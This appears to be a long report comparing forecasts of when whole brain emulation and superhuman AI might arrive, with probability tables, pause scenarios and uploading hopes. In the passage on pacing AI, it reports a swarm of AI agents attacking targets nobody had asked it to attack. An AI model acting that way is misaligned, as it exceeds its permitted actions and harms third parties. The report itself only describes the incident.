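Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast emulation by treating it as several separate problems that researchers will solve at different times. A Monte Carlo model repeats one calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result comes up. In Sandberg's model, an emulation needs enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a way to scan a whole brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run draws:

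- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, which sets the computing power required;
- the project's budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every power of ten equally likely;
- a future path for the price of computing, from a curve fitted to historical data, which levels off as machines approach physical limits;
- the year in which serious work on scanning begins, within 30 years of 2014;
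- the time scanning then takes, ten years on average with a standard deviation of ten;
- the time the neuroscience takes, which is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience).

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios in which an emulation arrives only once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For example, suppose computers become cheap enough in 2045 and work on scanning and neuroscience starts in 2030. If scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 25, the emulation arrives in 2055. Among the runs that succeeded, a quarter had an emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent had one before 2040. These dates exclude the fifth of all runs in which computers never became good enough.

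Hanson's main complaint, on his blog Overcoming Bias, was that the price of computing in the model soon reaches a permanent floor. When Sandberg replaced that curve with constant exponential growth, the median moved later, from 2064 to 2115, because the new curve follows the slower long-run trend and does not reflect the faster improvement after 2000. Two reasonable ways of drawing the price curve therefore gave medians half a century apart. An older set of price data gave 2059.

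Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. The hardware estimate is the most dated part of the model. If simulating a neuron takes only about five compartments, the 20,000 or so chips needed for a human emulation already exist, and the date depends on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg had no trend to follow for either. He described the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, and thought nobody could estimate how long it would take to learn to interpret a scan. He warned that if neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could arrive suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching.

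Hanson's own guess is less precise. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he expected the technology within a century, but he has elsewhere put it more than a century away. As of 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before any other cheap AGI.

Schons gives the earliest dates from anyone who has studied the whole process in detail. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the 2090s. The costs could be ten times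 higher.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated that emulations of the fish and the fly were three to eight years away, and said that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. This adds little evidence, because the institute was describing the report that Schons led, which Allen Institute researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024, including 33 who had published on how brains store memories and 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the causal processes inside the original brain so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent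 confident that one would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent thus expected a worm emulation at least a decade after Schons expects a fly emulation. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10 percent. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that researchers could, in theory, emulate an animal, including its long-term memories, from its preserved brain and general knowledge of the species. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the animal's neurons while it was alive.

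Only 7 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied to the survey, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people took part because they were keen on emulation or hostile to it. Respondents also had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human median is coarse.

Timing and definitions explain part of the 75-year gap between Schons's forecast and the survey's. The neuroscientists answered before Google released its PATHFINDER proofreading software. The survey also asked them about an emulation indistinguishable from the original, while Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. The gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it. The people who have looked hardest at the engineering are more optimistic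 than the neuroscientists, perhaps because they know more about scanning or because they like the project more.

### When superhuman AI might arrive

The AI forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, after a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

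Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November.

Their main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect it to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. This second milestone matters most for the comparison with emulation because it is nearly the same as superhuman AI.

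Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways:

- If the recent pace of progress continues without speeding up further, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027.
- Extending the trend in how much faster AI makes a company's own staff, by their own account, gives the middle of 2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
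- The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

The methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent. Most start from Anthropic's recent progress, and some rely on employees' judgement of how much AI helps them, which may be too generous. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the conclusion.

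The group's dates have moved a good deal within one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little and said they felt somewhat more confident. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

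Some of the group's earlier predictions had been too fast. *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent in the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress up to early 2026 had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 percent. By November, they thought the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Such changes are a reason to treat any single year with caution, but all of these dates fall before 2030.

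Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. OpenAI said in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because announcing it can attract staff and investors.

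Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He adds that when progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted arrival date.

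In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about careers and AI, compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18. Todd also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

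Todd's result is a reason to trust the shorter AI forecasts somewhat more. But it covers only 18 months of forecasts about tests and revenue, and forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive can't be checked yet. Emulation forecasts have no comparable record. The closest is Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 judgement that an attempt to emulate an invertebrate could begin immediately, which erred in the opposite direction by being too optimistic.

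### Forecasters who expect AI to take longer

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, one of the later forecasts among people who follow the field closely. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a rapid burst of AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Both consider this gap small and think governments should already be planning for either case. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

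*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions a step in the AI Futures Project's model, which treats the jump from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything as more of the same progress. Many people who expect AI to take longer think that something outside AI research will slow this jump, such as the need to collect data on other kinds of work. A company can check quickly whether a program runs or a model scores higher on a test, but it might need months or years to learn whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. METR studied only AI research, so its report is not evidence against this view. Tadepalli finds the view plausible but is not sure of it. He also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments.

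One reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do. A frozen brain model, which also could not learn, would have the same handicap in a job, but thousands of engineers are working on the problem for AI.

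AISafety.info lists Hanson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and some researchers surveyed by AI Impacts as expecting AGI to take a long time, perhaps over a century. Hanson's estimate assumed that AI would keep progressing at its old pace, but that pace has changed.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone could accept that AI will eventually automate AI research and still doubt that this will happen within a few years. Emulation would come first only if the delay lasted for decades. Even Erdil's median comes several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

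### Why the dates are so far apart

The most obvious difference between the two fields is funding. The few hundred people who work on emulation probably share funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI research and development receives $100–200 billion, several thousand times as much. The AI building programme is larger still. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

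Schons's dates depend on a steep rise in funding for emulation. At the current $25 million a year, raising the $100 million he wants for small animals would take four years, the $1 billion for a mouse would take 40, and the $30 billion for a human would take 1,200. Spending $30 billion in the decade before 2048 would require $3 billion a year, 120 times the current amount. The AI companies could easily afford this, and the whole programme would cost less than one year of AI research at his central figures. But nobody has promised the money, so his late-2040s date is one that a well-funded project might meet.

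AI companies can raise money more easily than emulation projects because they can sell systems that fall short of their final goal. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. A partial brain map or model could not earn anything comparable.

Experiments on brains are also much slower. An AI company can test a new training method by running a program, and can run thousands of these tests at once. Mapping the brain of a single fly or zebrafish has taken years.

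Schons expects AI to speed up parts of this work enormously, but doubts that the whole process will become much faster. Much of the time goes to surgery, chemistry and imaging, which computers cannot speed up. If software and laboratory work each take half of a project's time, and AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of its original time (0.5 + 0.05). Researchers also need years of practice to learn the laboratory skills, which nobody has fully written down.

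The last difference is how the parts of each project depend on one another. An emulation needs preservation, scanning, tracing, recording and modelling, and it fails if any one of them fails. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all five were ready would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Schons thinks the real process has dozens of steps like these.

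When a method stops working, AI developers can replace it more often than emulation researchers can. Todd identified four sources of recent AI progress: training on more data, learning from trial and error, giving models more time to compute an answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of continuing to work, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. One source alone might not be enough to reach superhuman AI, and all four may well fail together if money runs out. But a setback in one does not stop the others, whereas emulation needs both a reliable way of scanning brains and a way of modelling them.

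### The chance that emulation comes first

The forecasts can be combined into a single probability. Emulation comes first if it arrives in some period and superhuman AI has not arrived by then. Adding up the periods gives

P(emulation first) = sum over periods of (chance that emulation arrives in the period) × (chance that AI has not yet arrived).

The curves below are illustrative. Each row shows the percent chance that the technology has arrived by the end of the year at the top.

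| Curve | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 85 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Middle AI | 60 | 85 | 92 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Slow AI | 25 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Emulation, early | 0 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| Emulation, middle | 0 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 90 |
| Emulation, late | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 30 |

The fast AI curve is close to the AI Futures Project's view, the slow one is close to Erdil's, and the middle one lies between them. The early emulation curve gives a 50% chance of emulation by the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date. The middle one follows Sandberg's results, and the late one connects the median answers in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey with straight lines. The three emulation curves describe slightly different things. Schons expects a generic emulation first, so an upload would come later than the early curve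 suggests. Sandberg modelled a one-to-one copy of a scanned brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a copy that nobody could tell from its original, which is closer to an upload.

The next table shows the calculation for the two middle curves. The third column is the average of the chance that AI has not arrived by the start of the period and the chance that it has not arrived by the end. For 2041–2050, for example, that is the average of 15 and 8 percent.

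| Period | Emulation arrives | AI has not yet arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 2031–2040 | 2% | 27.5% | 0.55% |
| 2041–2050 | 18% | 11.5% | 2.07% |
| 2051–2060 | 20% | 6.5% | 1.30% |
| 2061–2080 | 35% | 4% | 1.40% |
| 2081–2100 | 15% | 2.5% | 0.38% |
| Total | 90% | | 5.7% |

Emulations that arrive after 2100 would add at most 0.2 percentage points. Repeating the sum for every pair of curves gives the following chances that emulation comes first, and does so this century:

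| | Fast AI | Middle AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, early | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| Emulation, middle | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Emulation, late | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |

The chance that emulation arrives first depends more on the AI curve than on the emulation curve. With the middle emulation curve, going from fast to slow AI multiplies that chance by about 14. With the middle AI curve, going from late to early emulation multiplies it by about seven. Even with the most favourable pair, slow AI and early emulation, the chance is less than one in three.

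The chance that emulation arrives first depends mostly on the chance that superhuman AI has not arrived by 2040, which is 15 percent on the middle curve. About nine-tenths of emulation's 5.7 percent chance of arriving first is from the years after 2040. If the middle AI curve reached only 40 percent by 2030 instead of 60, AI's median date would move from 2030 to 2032, but emulation's chance of arriving first would rise only to 5.9 percent. Doubling the chance that AI has not arrived, for 2040 and every later year, would raise it to 11 percent. Whether forecasters expect superhuman AI in 2027 or 2032 therefore has almost no effect on emulation's chance of arriving first, which depends far more on how likely today's methods are to stall for decades.

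The 5.7 percent figure is more likely to be too high than too low because of several assumptions behind it. Sandberg's dates exclude the one-fifth of his runs in which emulation never became possible, and including them would lower the figure to about 4.6 percent. His model also assumes that a scan contains enough information, while the neuroscientists in the survey were almost evenly divided on a similar point. The middle emulation curve requires a large increase in funding that has not begun.

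The calculation also wrongly treats the two dates as independent. A war, a long recession or a shortage of chips would delay both technologies. Weaker AI would also leave researchers with worse tools for tracing neurons. In those cases emulation would gain little from AI's delay. It could gain more if AI alone stalled because its methods had stopped producing progress, since money and talented people might then move to brain research, as Koene hopes. A deliberate pause in AI development, which none of the three AI curves explicitly allows for, could have a similar effect.

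## What could put emulation first, and how soon it could follow AI

On the middle forecasts, emulation has about a 6 percent chance of arriving before superhuman AI. Far more money, a cheaper and less exact kind of emulation, or a long pause in AI development could raise that chance. If none of these happens, emulation will probably come second. It could then follow within a year or take several decades, depending on how much superhuman AI can speed up laboratory work.

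### Far more money

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. According to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), emulation was attractive because software based directly on human brains might share human values. The strategy depended on AGI being some way off and on an effort that could greatly speed up emulation without creating new dangers.

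Some speakers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought a scan could take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple presented a ten-year plan for uploading that relied on expansion microscopy, antibodies that show which receptors a synapse has, and experiments on slices of human brain. AI would estimate the values that can't be measured in dead tissue. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about the plan, describes the aim as running AI safety researchers faster instead of making them more productive.

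McIntyre's five years end in 2028, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. His budget is only about an eighth of $0.8 billion, the lowest estimate for the microscopes' parts alone.

Money shortens any step that many machines or people can work on at once. Twice as many microscopes finish a scan in half the time, and the same is true of preparing the tissue. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates that technicians would spend about 1.5 hours on each of a human brain's 1.2 million one-millimetre blocks:

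1.2 million × 1.5 hours = 1.8 million hours, or about 900 working years.

A thousand people could do that in a year. Three or four rounds of staining would raise the total to about 1,500 working years.

Spending more won't speed up other steps. Gels need hours to set and swell, so preparing a brain takes at least several weeks. Lab-grown neurons need months to mature, and more money won't make light reach single cells deep in a living brain. Experiments also have to run in sequence when each depends on the result of the last. One group at the Foresight workshop, which wanted to model glia and other neglected parts of the brain, estimated that a first attempt would cost $3 million but that a complete model would take 50 years.

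A well-funded project could overlap some steps by taking risks. For example, it could scan a human brain before the mouse trials finished. If the trials then showed that the scan had missed an important chemical, the scan might be useless, and the scanning would already have destroyed the brain.

The workshop's three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Larger sums have since become available. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes Davi Bock's plan to apply across biology the imaging his laboratory used to photograph the female fly's brain. The budget is nearly as much as the world spends on emulation in a year, but much of it may go to tissue other than brains.

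Private investors have little reason to pay for a crash programme. Jacob Cannell argued at the workshop that emulated workers make economic sense only if they cost no more than AGI. An emulated worker would cost around $40,000 an hour to run, far more than AGI. The money would probably have to come from a government or a very rich donor.

Suppose one came forward and the chance of a human emulation rose to 40 percent by 2040, 70 percent by 2050, 80 percent by 2060 and 90 percent by 2080. These dates are well ahead of Schons's optimistic ones. Emulation would then have about a 15 percent chance of arriving first under the middle AI curve from the forecasts, and about 5 percent under the fast curve, because in that case superhuman AI would probably exist by 2030.

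### A cheaper, less exact emulation

Another group at the Foresight Institute workshop proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", a project costing about $10 million. Researchers would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life and train an artificial neural network to reproduce its behaviour, using what they know about brain wiring to limit the network's structure. They would test the model of a two-year-old mouse by comparing how the model and the mouse react to new tasks. They would also scan the mouse's connectome to check that the model and the mouse were equivalent.

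The commenter on Byrnes's post had suggested much the same thing without the scan, which is the part that could distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Unless the check covered only a small piece of the brain, the scan would require a first mouse connectome, which would cost at least $100 million, ten times the project's whole budget.

In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Catalin Mitelut proposes combining detailed records of behaviour with recordings of neurons, and thinks this may be a nearer goal than recording every neuron. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, discusses a similar approach for people, using brain scans and eye movements as training data for AI. It describes full emulation as "in some ways, the worst and least efficient way of approaching AGI".

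Stanford University has started a project along these lines, with ten rounds of experiments that will feed a single model of the human brain, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner shows where their brains are active, and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic field show when. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to collect data for five years, and that there are doubts about whether the model will be useful or even feasible.

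A model like this could exist in the early 2030s, before superhuman AI if the slower forecasts are right. But each MRI measurement covers thousands of neurons, so the data would fit many different circuits equally well. Even if the Stanford model predicted the scans very well, it would therefore be a simulation rather than an emulation.

A rough calculation shows how much a copy based only on behaviour would lose. Suppose that a person's speech and movements reveal 100 bits of information a second, for 16 waking hours a day over 50 years. The total is

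100 × 57,600 × 365 × 50 ≈ 10¹¹ bits.

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If each held one bit, together they would hold 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, over 1,600 times as much. Many synapses may be redundant, so a good copy might not need them all. But a memory that never affected what the person said or did would leave no trace in the recordings, and the network would have to fill the gap with something made up.

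The result would also lose much of the advantage the workshop hoped for. People who want emulation to come first for safety are relying on its inner workings being human, and a network trained on a person's behaviour could behave unlike that person in situations the recordings did not cover. Such a network is AI built from scratch with unusual training data, so if it reached human ability before any emulation did, AI would have come first.

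A less exact model could still be useful after a full emulation exists, though it would not make emulation arrive sooner. Researchers could train a smaller network that imitates the emulation and might take much less computing power to run. djbinder thinks this would probably work for imitating the next few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years.

### A long pause in AI development

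The next table shows how long a pause would have to last. It repeats the earlier calculation with the middle AI curve, but moves that curve later by the length of the pause. The pause is assumed to start now and hold completely, while emulation research continues at its usual pace.

| Length of pause | Emulation, early | Emulation, middle | Emulation, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 1% |
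| 10 years | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 20 years | 44% | 24% | 4% |
| 30 years | 64% | 42% | 8% |

The pause would need to last about 23 years on the early emulation curve, and about 35 on the middle one, to give emulation an even chance of arriving first. On the late curve, even a 30-year pause would do little to raise the chance. A pause would do more if combined with a crash programme. If that programme met the dates assumed above, a ten-year pause would raise the chance to about 38 percent.

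Any pause this long could easily collapse. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 31 percent chance of lasting 23 years. If the yearly risk were 10 percent, its chance of lasting that long would be 9 percent.

The rules of the pause might also slow emulation. Unless the agreement made an exception, a limit on large computing clusters could stop anyone from running a human emulation, which needs around 20,000 AI chips. A government worried enough to hold AI back for decades might also restrict emulation research, fearing that partial results could help AI developers.

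Slowing AI down has become a serious political question in late 2026, but nearly all the discussion is about much shorter delays. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

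*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He said Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

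Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait in these rules would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Emulation would need 23 years on its early curve, about 55 times the longest of these delays.

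The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so doing so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Amodei mentions a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence that supports steps like those he proposed.

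But TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic". In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. A pause of several years has serious advocates, but hardly anyone in these discussions is asking for a pause of 23 years.

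### How soon emulation could follow AI

If superhuman AI comes first, it could help to build an emulation. djbinder assumes that such an AI would trace and proofread neurons at almost no cost, design better experiments and write faster algorithms. The remaining work is mostly physical, and much of it has to happen in order:

1. **Find the rules of plasticity.** The AI could run experiments on lab-grown neurons, which take months to mature, or simulate the molecules inside synapses. Simulation is very expensive today. Ten seconds in the life of one dendritic spine, the tiny bump that receives a synapse, took about 2,400 processor-core-hours to simulate, and that included only one chain of chemical reactions. Superhuman AI could make simulations cheaper, but it could not make neurons grow much faster.
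2. **Test the method on mice.** Researchers would scan a mouse, build the model, compare it with real animals and correct the method. Even if each cycle took only two months, djbinder expects this stage to take at least several months.
3. **Prepare and scan a human brain.** The chemistry takes several weeks at the least. The length of the scan depends on how many microscopes are available.

Mouse trials are of little use until the first step has produced some rules, and there is little point in scanning a person until the mouse models work. djbinder estimates that the whole process would take about six months at the very best, if simulation works well, every step succeeds the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment is available. It would more likely take over a year, and a cautious team might also want to test monkeys.

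Most of the $10 billion would go toward scanning faster. The parts for one microscope would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the money would cover parts for 100,000 to 200,000 microscopes. Scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so that many microscopes would finish in one to two months. But the world now makes only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. At 300 a year, making even the 16,000 needed for a one-year scan would take more than 50 years, so new factories would have to start production while the first two steps were under way.

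The table shows how the time might divide between the steps. The six-month total is djbinder's, but the division is only an illustration.

| Step | Everything works | Some setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of plasticity | 2 months | 6 months (two batches of neurons) |
| Mouse trials | 2 months (one cycle) | 6 months (three cycles) |
| Human preparation and scan | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 6 months | 16 months |

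Neither total leaves time to check the finished emulation. At five times natural speed, about the most that current chips might allow, researchers would need two years to find out whether it stayed sane for ten years of its own life.

A superhuman AI might find a quicker way to scan, but djbinder doubts it. Any method has to extract petabytes of information specific to one person from details about 15 nanometres wide throughout the brain. No known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it.

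Schons thinks chemistry and physics limit the speed of laboratory work, which implies a longer gap. He was explaining why recent AI progress had not shortened his own dates, not discussing a superhuman AI with $10 billion to spend, but those physical limits would apply to that AI too.

Much of the disagreement is about how many rounds of trial and error the work needs. If each round takes two months, three rounds take six months and thirty take five years. Superhuman AI could learn more from each round and so might need fewer. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take, because no one has yet completed the process even for a worm.

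Brain mapping offers some evidence of what AI can do now. The stages of Wellcome's 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain would take 14 to 22 years if done one after another, including 7 to 15 years of proofreading. The 80-fold speedup claimed for PATHFINDER would cut proofreading to one to two months, but the whole project would still take a little over seven years, making it only two to three times faster.

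That result supports Schons, but AI can also reduce physical work somewhat, for example by sharpening coarse images so that a project needs to scan fewer pixels. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, which takes five of the remaining seven years.

If someone is willing to pay for it, whole brain emulation seems more likely to follow superhuman AI by one to several years than by six months or several decades. Whether anyone would pay is also uncertain, since a world with superhuman AI would have little economic need for a slow and expensive human emulation.

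### What a head start would be worth

Even if emulation comes second, its arrival date could matter if governments paused AI development soon after AI became capable enough to help build emulations. Emulated people might help make the next stage of AI safe, but only if they arrived before the pause collapsed. djbinder uses this scenario to estimate what emulation research done now would be worth.

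Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the number of months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months that earlier research saves. With a constant h, the chance that the pause lasts t months is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The head start makes a difference only if the pause would have lasted T − Δ months but not T:

gain = e^(−h(T−Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT).

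A very stable pause gives a small gain, since emulation would arrive in time anyway. A very fragile one also gives a small gain, since it would collapse before either date. The gain is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the pause lasts on average as long as the building takes. Putting that value into the formula gives

largest gain ≈ Δ / (eT).

djbinder takes T to be 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months. The largest gain is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. Because the pause is unlikely to have exactly the right stability, djbinder uses 0.3 points instead.

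djbinder then assumes a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to such a pause and emulations turn out to be useful, and that having them in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. The 1 percent and the ten points are guesses, and the result changes in direct proportion to each.

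The formula is also inaccurate unless Δ is much smaller than T. If research halved a 12-month build, the formula would give 18 percentage points, but the exact calculation would give up to 25.

The assumption of a constant chance of collapse is also questionable, because treaties often have end dates and governments may reconsider a pause at known moments, such as after an election. If the pause were equally likely to end on any date between months 9 and 15, finishing 0.3 months earlier, at around month 12, would raise the chance of finishing before the pause ends by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points. That is more than five times the supposed maximum.

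The estimate of 0.3 months matters most. It follows from djbinder's view that finding the rules of plasticity needs AI close to AGI, which could quickly redo most of what researchers achieve before then. If experiments on flies and fish showed in advance which molecules a model can leave out, they might save three months instead, and the largest gain would be about 9 percentage points. If Schons's more pessimistic view of laboratory work is right, T would be longer, so each month saved would matter less, but early research might save more months.

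## What the order means for uploading as a way for humans to continue

Many people who want emulation expect machines to surpass living brains. If a mind depends on the brain's organisation rather than its material, a computer that reproduced the organisation would have a human mind, and a future run by machines could still be a human one. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

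Eon Systems, which announced an uploaded fly in March 2026, gives its aim in the heading of its home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. It lists Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among its advisers. Eon's *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of the home page, describes digital humans who never get sick or die and are "aligned by definition", meaning that their goals would match human goals because they are human. The draft prices the first uploads, for terminal patients and early adopters, at $7 million each, falling to $100,000 by the sixth year. Schons expects each human brain map to cost tens of billions of dollars even after the first. The draft also credits the fly's behaviour to its wiring alone, which Eon's own technical account contradicts. If Eon's founders wrote the draft, it is better evidence of what they hope to do than of what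 they can do.

The hope comes in three versions, which need different things:

- **Human minds of some kind go on existing.** A generic emulation would be enough.
- **Particular people go on living.** This needs uploads of those people.
- **Humans in digital form stay in control of events.** This needs emulations that can compete with AI, or that hold power for some other reason.

If superhuman AI comes first, that most weakens the hope of staying in control. The other two hopes could survive a long delay, provided that somebody still wants to build emulations and is able to.

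### Making a living after AI

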